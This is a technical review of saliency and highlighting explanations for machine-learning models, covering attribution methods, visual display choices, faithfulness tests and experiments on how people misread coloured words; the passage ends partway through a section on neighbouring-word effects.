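# How the visual form of saliency and highlighting explanations shapes what people infer about a machine-learning model

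## From a model's scores to a picture that someone reads

A saliency explanation is a picture that marks which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's decision. It might highlight in red the words that led a program to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, or light up the spots in a photograph of the retina that affected the grade a program gave it. Both are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate procedure produces them after the model has made its decision, so the model itself can have any level of complexity. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that many current explanation methods are of this kind, and that people without technical training often cannot make sense of the results.

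A picture that explains a model's output is usually based on a feature attribution, a method that gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its importance to that output. A saliency map shows these scores as colour over the image or text. Highlighting is cruder, marking some words or regions as important and leaving the rest unmarked. The reader (the person who receives the explanation) generally sees only the display, the visual form that someone chose for the scores. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this their starting point in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, observing that researchers had carefully justified their attribution methods but said little about how to display the scores.

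### What the numbers mean

The simplest score is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and asked how the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ responds to each pixel $x_i$ of an image $x$:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The number is the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount.

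A gradient can be zero for a feature on which the whole decision depends. Consider a model with one input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero, yet without the input the output would have been 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to motivate integrated gradients. Their method picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, for instance), walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

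$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output, and the score is the part of the change in output between baseline and input that the method assigns to feature $i$. In the one-input model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change. The scores of all features always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, but they depend on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a 2017 paper, compared two baselines on the same image network and found that they produced different maps.

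Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the proceeds:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. The result is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the features before it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Most models cannot run with a word or a pixel missing, so Lundberg and Lee replaced $f(S)$ with the model's expected output given the features in $S$.

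These definitions are all reasonable, but they can disagree. Take a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation, which here replaces absent features with their baseline values, credits one half to each input, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supplied the example, conceded that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

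Both 2017 papers offered proofs that their method was the only one with certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee's properties include that the scores add up to the prediction and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) repeats that argument. But the proof holds only once one has defined what it means to leave a feature out, a choice much like that of a baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and offers new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. A map of "importance" therefore always depends on a particular definition of importance, and readers can rarely tell from the picture which one was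 used.

### From numbers to colour

Someone then has to turn the scores into a picture, and the choices involved are easy to overlook because software makes most of them by default. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch models, is a convenient example because its source code (here as of June 2026) shows every step.

A colour image has three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which must be reduced to one for display. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three, ignoring sign. Captum adds them up. Julia-XAI's *Getting started*, the tutorial for a set of explanation packages in the Julia language, offers either the sum or the norm (the square root of the summed squares). For a pixel with +0.3 in one channel, −0.3 in another and nothing in the third, the sum is 0 and the norm is about 0.42, so the pixel stands out only in the picture that uses the norm.

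A negative score means that the feature pulled the output down, but Captum's default for images discards the sign and colours by size alone. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that discarding the sign gave clearer pictures for photographs. They suggested that this was because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which were always white on black. Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) call discarding the sign potentially dangerous, because without it the maps of two very different networks can look alike.

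Normalising fits the scores to the range of the colour scale. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to another attribution library, describes two methods. One divides by the largest absolute score in the image, which keeps zero at the middle of the scale. The other stretches the scores so that the lowest is at one end of the scale and the highest is at the other. If the scores run from −0.5 to 1.0, the second method puts zero a third of the way up, so a pixel with no influence appears pink on a white-to-red scale.

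A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest, and a brightness scale that reaches up to them leaves everything else nearly black. Clipping reduces this problem by capping the highest scores. Sundararajan and colleagues measured the effect on a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat". Without clipping, the map showed roughly the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across their test images, a viewer would have needed to see about 150,000 pixels out of a million to cover 80% of the attribution. In the fireboat picture, the weakest of the pixels that together made up 75% of the attribution had a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which the eye cannot tell from black. Capping all scores at the 99th percentile raised that brightness to about 50, but it also made all the pixels above the cap look equally important.

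Readers may not want the extra coverage. The same team showed five board-certified ophthalmologists clipped and unclipped maps side by side for 87 retinal images. Two doctors judged each image, and they preferred the unclipped map by about two to one. The unclipped map missed important features more often, but the clipped map tended to highlight irrelevant ones, and the team concluded that it had clipped too much. The team did not measure whether either map improved diagnosis.

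Smoothing can change the scores themselves or only how they are drawn. SmoothGrad, the method in Smilkov and colleagues' paper, changes the scores. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. The gains diminished beyond about 50 copies. A display function described in the TruLens library's documentation, *Visualization Methods*, changes only the drawing. It blurs the scores, drops those below a threshold and, by default, leaves out negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues also tidied the drawing, by filling small holes and erasing stray specks, but they acknowledged that a model may really rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case the tidier picture is less accurate.

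There is no shared convention for the colour scale. Red stands for negative scores in Captum's signed maps and for positive scores in Zennit's blue-white-red scale, so a reader who has learned one library's pictures will read the other's backwards. A score twice as high also does not look twice as bright, because human perception of brightness is not linear.

The last step is to lay the colours over the input. Captum's blended map puts them at half opacity on a grey copy of the photograph, which shows where each score belongs but hides some of the original. Some methods instead multiply the scores by the pixel values. The result looks sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. They also noted that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even when the network used the ball to recognise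 the picture.

People also use colour to show the scores of words, though Sundararajan and colleagues set text aside in a footnote because one can simply print a number next to each word. Experiments such as those of Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, have since found that readers misjudge coloured words in systematic ways. Captum's function for text clips scores to the range from −1 to 1 and colours words green or red. It does no scaling, so whoever calls it must choose the scale.

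### One review, drawn twice

An example with invented numbers shows how much that choice matters. A model gives the review "The soup was quite good" a 0.56 probability of being positive. With a baseline of 0.50, the scores for the five words must add up to 0.06. Suppose the drawing rule is the one Schuff and colleagues used, in which a score between 0 and 1 sets the saturation of red, from white at 0 to full red at 1. One designer divides each score by the largest score in the sentence, 0.040. Another divides by the largest score anywhere in a collection of reviews, 0.400, which belongs to the word "superb" in a different review.

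| Word | Score | Saturation, scaled within the sentence | Saturation, scaled across the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| soup | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| was | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| quite | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| good | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first picture shows "good" in the strongest red the screen can display, while the second shows it in a pink so faint that a hurried reader might take it for white. Both pictures show the same scores from the same model, and neither designer has made a mistake.

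Each picture supports a different comparison. Scaling within the sentence shows that "good" counted for four times as much as "soup". It also makes at least one word fully red in every review with any positive score, even when the model's prediction is close to 50/50, as it was here. (When Captum's image functions have to divide by a number very close to zero, they print a warning that the picture may mislead.) Scaling across the collection shows that no word in this review affected the model's output much, but it makes the differences between the words nearly invisible. A logarithmic scale is a compromise. *KnowledgeVIS* (2024), a tool for comparing the words that language models predict in fill-in-the-blank sentences, uses one across its whole data set because a few words have high probabilities and a great many have low ones. With 0.002 as the smallest score in the collection, a logarithmic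 scale would give "good" a saturation of about 0.57, a medium pink, and "soup" about 0.30, so the four-to-one ratio would look more like two to one.

### Three questions about the same picture

A reader who concludes from the first picture that the model was confident would be wrong, but the error would not come from the scores. Discussions of saliency maps often conflate three questions that need separate answers.

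One question is whether the scores are faithful, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model computed. If "good" has the highest score, removing it should change the output more than removing "soup". Testing this is attractive because it doesn't require readers. However, an input with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

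Another question is whether readers perceive the scores as the display presents them. An experimenter can point at a word, ask how important it was to the model, and compare the answer, the word's perceived importance, with its score. Schuff and colleagues stress that this question is independent of faithfulness, since people can misread a perfectly faithful map.

Even when the scores are faithful and the reader reads the colours correctly, the reader can still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Researchers usually test for this with forward simulation, in which readers predict the model's output for a given input. Their simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the actual outputs. Suppose the model in the example only adds up pleasant words. A reader correctly sees that "good" mattered most, infers that the model recognises praise, and predicts that it will label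 "The soup was not good" negative, but the model labels it positive.

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the reader's side into perceiving the marks, comprehending what they stand for, and interpreting them as information about the model. They argue that the last step draws on what the reader already knows about the subject and the model. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that a map may also puzzle the reader because the model reasons differently from a human, in which case the explanation is not at fault.

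Plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to a person, answers none of the three questions, but people easily mistake it for faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for what their network was doing, so they inspected 200 images and judged, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad did well by that standard. But if a network identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, and it would score poorly by the same standard. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered dots in ordinary gradient maps might accurately show how the network worked.

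Researchers disagree about where in this chain most misreading begins. Some put correct scores first, because a map of wrong scores will mislead people however well it is drawn. They would put money and effort into better attribution methods and treat the display as less important. Others think the display distorts the scores, because the same score can look more or less important depending on the length of the word, the shades around it and the scale. They would adjust the colours or replace them, for instance with bars. Other researchers start from belief projection, the reader's habit of expecting the model to decide and reason as they would. If readers do this, they will interpret even a flawless drawing of faithful scores as closer to what they already thought. Still others think a highlight is ambiguous, since a marked word might be one piece of evidence among several or part of a summary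 of everything the model used. Changing the colours can't resolve this, so someone has to tell the reader what a mark stands for.

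## The view that correct scores matter most and display is secondary

If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful saliency map will highlight the water. People who grade maps by whether the colour falls on the object will reject it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made the same point in *RISE* about a network that recognises a car by the road, and argued for keeping people out of the evaluation.

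Researchers who put correct scores first argue that if the scores are displayed badly, anyone can redraw them, whereas a clear display of wrong scores only makes it easier to learn something false.

### Why people should not be the judges

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) generalizes the argument. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its decision, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. If they are asked whether it is right, they can only report whether it makes sense to them, which is plausibility. An answer key made by people, such as a list of the words that ought to matter in a review, has the same defect, because maps score well for resembling human reasons. Such a key also works badly for the model's mistakes, which need explaining as much as its successes do.

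Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation for that prediction. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the program actually reached its prediction, a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without accurately showing what the model used, so measuring what people do with it, rather than what they think of it, does not establish that it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Their decisions improve, although none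 of the highlighting reflects what the model used.

This is a strong argument against relying on people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. It does not show that how people read explanations is unimportant, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that user performance matters for judging whether an explanation is useful. The conclusion that display is secondary also depends on the assumption that a more correct map leaves its reader better informed.

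### Networks with their learning erased

The best-known evidence against judging saliency maps by eye comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests a saliency method without knowing what the right map looks like. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, a map that explains the network should change. For example, in a model that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient scores are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so new weights give a new map.

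Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They worked in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the image, and drew new saliency maps after each step. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They compared each map with the original by eye and by several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

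In their other test, they shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially under both tests, and so did the coarse maps that Grad-CAM produces from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation did badly. It produces crisp maps by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. These maps did not change however many of the weights were random, and neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from the two methods. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map looked different but still marked most of the digit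 as important.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with those from the trained network. When positive and negative signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A display that colours pixels by size alone, as Captum does by default, therefore hides much of the difference between a trained network and a damaged one. Even this result, a favourite of those who put the scores first, depends partly on how the scores are displayed.

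Adebayo and colleagues traced the deceptive pictures to edges. They ran an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no model at all, and got images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to give an output $l$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

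$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where the $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky every pixel has the same pattern of ones and zeros around it, and so the same gradient. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and a line appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input add false structure of their own: since black pixels always score 0, a white digit on black keeps its shape whatever the gradient is.

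Objects have edges, so a map that highlights edges also outlines the object. Someone who expects the network to have used the bird in a photo sees the bird's outline in the map and takes it as confirmation.

Later papers have narrowed what the checks can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) critiques the version of the test that starts from the output layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes the check's published weaknesses and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative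 for the task.

Randomisation tests still find problems in saliency methods, including SmoothGrad, which had done well when its inventors judged it by eye. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the weights of a network that detects crop diseases and compared the old and new saliency maps for 40 apple images. Randomising the classifier at the top of the network cut the correlation between the maps to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but it stayed at 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad correlation was 0.81 after the next block was randomised too, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were randomised.

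### Deleting what the map marks as important

A sanity check can rule a method out, but it can't choose between two methods that pass. For that, researchers often use a deletion test. The version in *RISE* runs as follows:

1. Give the network the whole image and record the probability of the class it chose.
2. Set the pixels with the highest scores to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability again.
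3. Continue down the ranking until the image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the map highlights the pixels the network relied on, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small. In an invented example, a network labels a photograph a goldfish with probability 0.9, and a quarter of the pixels are removed at each step. Removing them in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, while another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the areas are about 0.21 and 0.51, so the first map scores better.

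Petsiuk and colleagues used the test to compare their own method, also called RISE, with three others on ResNet-50, a standard image network. RISE scored 0.108. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image, scored 0.122, Grad-CAM scored 0.123, and a method that covers one square of the image at a time scored 0.142. RISE calculates its scores by dimming thousands of random combinations of regions and recording the output, which is close to what the test does, so one would expect it to do well.

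The deletion test uses only the order of the pixels, so it does not measure whether the strengths of the colours are right. A map that gives two regions scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although a reader would see one strong patch and one faint patch in the first map and two nearly equal patches in the second.

A more familiar objection is that an image with many pixels removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. Petsiuk and colleagues were aware that removing or adding pixels can create false evidence. For example, a network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the problem by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50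 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the images, and the original network had failed largely because they differed from its training data.

ROAR (for "remove and retrain") deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. One test used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and a deliberately terrible ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the terrible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

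On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than random selection. SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps, did worse than a single map, but a variant that squares the maps before averaging them did far better than chance. No one could have found this by looking at the maps, which is the strongest practical argument for computational tests. However, ROAR evaluates newly trained networks rather than the one the maps explained. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy may hold up even when important pixels are removed, because the remaining pixels carry the same information.

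### Whether more correct maps help readers

None of this involves people reading the explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a March 2026 preprint since revised, Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people learn more from more correct explanations. They set the correctness of explanations at chosen levels and measured what people learned from them.

Baer and colleagues avoided photographs because people can often recognise the object without help from the map. Instead, they showed each reader a curve of 200 points that moved up and down at random. To each curve they had added a stretch of 30 points with either a peak, which made the curve "Class A", or a valley, which made it "Class B". The random movement produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added stretch was hard to find by eye. They told readers that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no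 model. The added peak or valley alone determined the class, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

The explanation was a heat map over the curve, with some noise added to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. In the fully correct version, the highlighted region covered the 30 points that determined the class. In the other versions, Baer and colleagues shifted the region sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped those points and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to them. The colours were equally strong and smooth at every level of correctness. Even the fully correct map showed only where to look, and readers still had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other.

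The study measured forward simulation. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, seeing the real answer after each one, then predicted another 20 without feedback. Only the last 20 counted. Half belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50%. The 200 participants were recruited online, lived in the UK or the US, and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw maps of only one level.

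| Overlap with the true region | Readers | Mean simulation accuracy | Standard deviation | Readers who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Compared with fully correct maps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The drop of 8.1 points between 85% and 70% was also statistically significant. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but that difference remains unresolved because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

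Accuracy fell almost no further between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which the maps stop helping. They may be right, but readers at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

Among the 51 readers who saw fully correct maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly while many others stayed near chance, a split that is not visible in the averages. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers named the rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the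 curve.

Readers were poor judges of their own understanding, as Jacovi and Goldberg would have predicted. When the maps were 70% and 55% correct, readers' accuracy was barely above chance, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the maps were fully correct. Readers' ratings of their understanding had a weak to moderate correlation with their accuracy when the maps were fully correct, and mostly almost none otherwise.

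The experiment used one simple rule, one kind of data and one kind of error. Real attribution methods may scatter their errors or favour certain features, and readers might handle those errors better or worse than a shifted block. Because every group saw a map, it is unclear whether the 70% maps merely failed to help or drew attention away from the right place. The supposed AI was always right, so a map that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task, which is often untrue of real models.

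### What a computational ranking leaves open

A ranking of methods by computational scores therefore can't stand in for a ranking by how well people understand the model. RISE beat LIME by 0.014 on the deletion test, but nobody knows how to convert an area under a deletion curve into a percentage of overlap, let alone into correct predictions by readers. It is therefore unclear whether the gap lies in the range where correctness makes a difference. Baer and colleagues review three image studies of real methods, by Nguyen and others in 2021, Colin and others in 2022, and Kares and others in 2026. None found that methods with better computational scores reliably served people better. But the methods also produced maps that looked different, so the comparisons could not isolate the effect of correctness.

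Defenders of this view have good replies. The experiment did show that correctness matters, since high accuracy disappeared when correctness fell to 70%. It also supports the warning against using people's performance to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because many readers failed with maps that were correct by construction. An engineer looking for a fault in a model needs the true scores, however an untrained reader would interpret them, and can test a method on models with deliberately planted faults. Experiments with coloured words have also found that colour strength affects readers' ratings of importance more than other influences do, which suggests that the display conveys much of the score.

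These replies support the importance of correctness better than they support the claim that display is secondary. Baer and colleagues kept the look of the maps constant, so they did not compare the effects of correctness and display. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves thought that perfect faithfulness was probably out of reach, and wanted a way to judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. That threshold depends on who uses the explanation and for what, and finding it requires testing with readers. The 28 people who scored below 80% with fully correct maps are the hardest result to reconcile with the view. A better attribution method could not have helped them, because their maps already marked the right part of the curve.

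## Coloured words are misread in systematic ways

A correct map can also mislead at an earlier point, when the reader judges the scores from the colours. Researchers who think the display distorts the scores focus on this step. If they are right, readers miss some of the benefit of a better attribution method when its results are shown as coloured text.

The main evidence comes from experiments by Schuff and colleagues (2022), who asked people directly how important single words seemed.

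### Ratings of randomly coloured words

Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, took part in the first experiment. Each person saw the same 150 short sentences from English reviews, in a different order, and was told that a model had judged whether the reviews were positive or negative. Every word had a background colour between white and full red. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one selected word was to the model, such as the name in "Great Service, Thanks Don". This produced 7,500 ratings. Three trap sentences were included to check that people were paying attention, and one person who failed all three was replaced.

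Schuff and colleagues coloured each word according to a random score between 0 and 1, rather than one computed from a model, and drew new scores for each participant. They wanted to study how people read scores regardless of the method that produces them, and random scores cover the whole range evenly. They also argued that scores which make no sense are a fair test, because a saliency map should reflect the model's reasoning, which may not make sense either.

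Random scores also let an experimenter separate the effect of colour from the effects of a word's length and meaning. In a real map of a review, long and emotional words such as "disappointing" will often have high scores, while "the" and "was" have low ones. If people then rate "disappointing" as important, the experimenter can't tell whether the colour, the length or the meaning persuaded them. With random scores, "the" is as likely to be deep red as "disappointing" is. However, people then see many maps that no competent model would produce, and some may respond by ignoring the colours and giving their own opinion.

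The text was in a fixed-width font, so the coloured area behind a word was exactly proportional to its number of letters. The team left out a practice round because they wanted to see whether ratings changed as people gained experience.

### How the analysis separates the influences

Each word has a colour, length, position and meaning, so comparing average ratings would mix their effects. Schuff and colleagues fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, which estimates the contribution of each influence separately.

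"Ordinal" means that the model treats the ratings as ordered labels, without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. It supposes that the reader has an impression of importance on a continuous scale, called the latent scale because nobody observes it, and that six thresholds cut this scale into the seven ratings. In the English experiment the estimated thresholds were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22. An impression of 3.0 falls between 1.31 and 3.29, which is the band for a rating of 3. Suppose that a longer word with the same colour adds 0.5 to the impression. The total of 3.5 falls in the band for a 4. Had the impression started at 2.0, the same addition would have left the rating at 3. (Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model really gives each rating a probability, and the addition makes the higher ratings more likely.)

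"Additive" means that the impression is a sum of contributions:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{saturation}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{saturation},\ \text{word length}) + \dots + b_r + c_r\cdot\text{saturation} + \dots$$

Each $f$ is a smooth curve whose shape the model learns from the ratings. It could be a straight line, or rise and then fall. The fitting procedure penalises complicated curves and can flatten a curve completely if the factor does not help explain the ratings. Terms like $f_3$ allow two factors to interact, so that length might matter more for pale words than for dark ones.

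The terms with the subscript $r$ are random effects, which make the model "mixed" and vary by reader. A reader who gives high ratings to everything has a high $b_r$, and one who responds strongly to small differences in colour has a high $c_r$. Without these terms, a few generous raters could look like an effect of the words they happened to see. Readers differed clearly in both respects. The sentences also had their own random effects, but showed no reliable differences once the model had accounted for the listed factors.

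### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour strength had by far the largest effect. Ratings rose with saturation except for an irregularity near full red, so people mostly read the map as intended. But five other factors also had statistically significant effects.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and fell for longer words. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger red area behind longer words. They do not settle on a reason for the fall, which became stronger over roughly the first 55 sentences and then weakened.

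Participants also gave a word of a given shade a lower rating when more of the words around it were redder. The team concluded that people compare colours with each other instead of with a fixed scale from white to full red, and participants' comments support this. One gave "Best" a 2 because the other words in the sentence had deeper shades. Another counted four levels of red and rated "Absolutely" 3 because it seemed the third darkest.

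Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. The proposed cause is again comparison, because a longer sentence contains more shades and usually a wider range of them. If scores are random, a word with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being the reddest in a two-word sentence, but only a 4% chance in a ten-word sentence. This may not be a separate effect from rank. The analysis divided each word's rank by the length of the sentence, so the reddest word has a value of 0.5 in a two-word sentence and 0.1 in a ten-word sentence. Some of the apparent effect of sentence length may therefore be an effect of rank.

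Ratings also rose gradually during the experiment and had not levelled off after 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people begin cautiously to leave room at the top of the scale for redder words that might come later. Finally, emotionally strong words, whether positive or negative, got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. The team attributes this to belief projection, in which readers partly rate how important the word is to themselves.

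Word frequency, position in the sentence, capitalisation and grammatical role had no significant effect in this experiment. Another habit was visible in the comments but not in the statistics. Some participants treated a very pale background as no colour at all and gave the word a 1, although the saliency scores have no such boundary between "a little" and "nothing". One participant supposed that the model had probably not even noticed a surname.

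### The same test in German

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to see whether the effects depended on English or on reviews. The sentences were longer, the supposed model checked facts, and the colours were again random. The participants gave 3,750 ratings.

Colour strength, word length, sentence length and order of presentation all had significant effects again, though two of the curves changed shape. Ratings rose with word length up to about 15 characters and then stayed level, whereas the English ratings had started to fall after eight. German has longer words, partly because it joins nouns into compounds, so its readers may have a different idea of what a long word is. The effect of order levelled off about halfway through. The team suspects that people settled on a way of using the scale sooner because longer sentences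 showed them more colours per screen.

The effect of rank did not recur, and the experiment did not test sentiment. Position in the sentence, capital letters and grammatical role affected ratings in German, although they had not in English. Readers rated numbers and expressions of time such as "today" higher than other words of the same colour, perhaps because such details matter when checking a fact. German capitalises every noun, so the higher ratings for capitalised words may have more to do with their being nouns than with how the letters look.

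### The influence of neighbouring words

These analyses all treat each rated word separately, but people often read in phrases. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", a reader is unlikely to consider "York" without "New". In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes the perceived importance of the next.

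They used the same question and the same kind of statistical model, with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a model that supposedly separated fact from non-fact. In one experiment, 64 people rated randomly coloured words. In the other, 36 people saw SHAP scores (Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values) for BART-large-MNLI, a language model used as a fact checker. The team scaled the colours so that the largest SHAP score in the data, 0.405, appeared at full strength.

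For each rated word, the analysis took the difference in score between the word and its neighbour, and estimated the effect separately for left and right neighbours and for neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed the smallest unit in the sentence's grammatical tree and occurred together unusually often in a collection of 7 million Wikipedia sentences. "Ice hockey" and "Air Force" meet both criteria, while "of the" is very frequent but fails the grammatical one.

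The team describes two opposite effects that a neighbouring word's colour can have on how important readers rate a word. Assimilation moves the rating towards the neighbour's score, so a deep red "New" makes a medium red "York" seem more important. Contrast moves the rating away from the neighbour's score, so a deep red neighbour makes the word seem less important. With random colours, left neighbours within a phrase produced assimilation when the rated word's own score was between 0.25 and 0.75. Right neighbours within a phrase had no significant effect. Neighbours outside the phrase, on either side, produced contrast.

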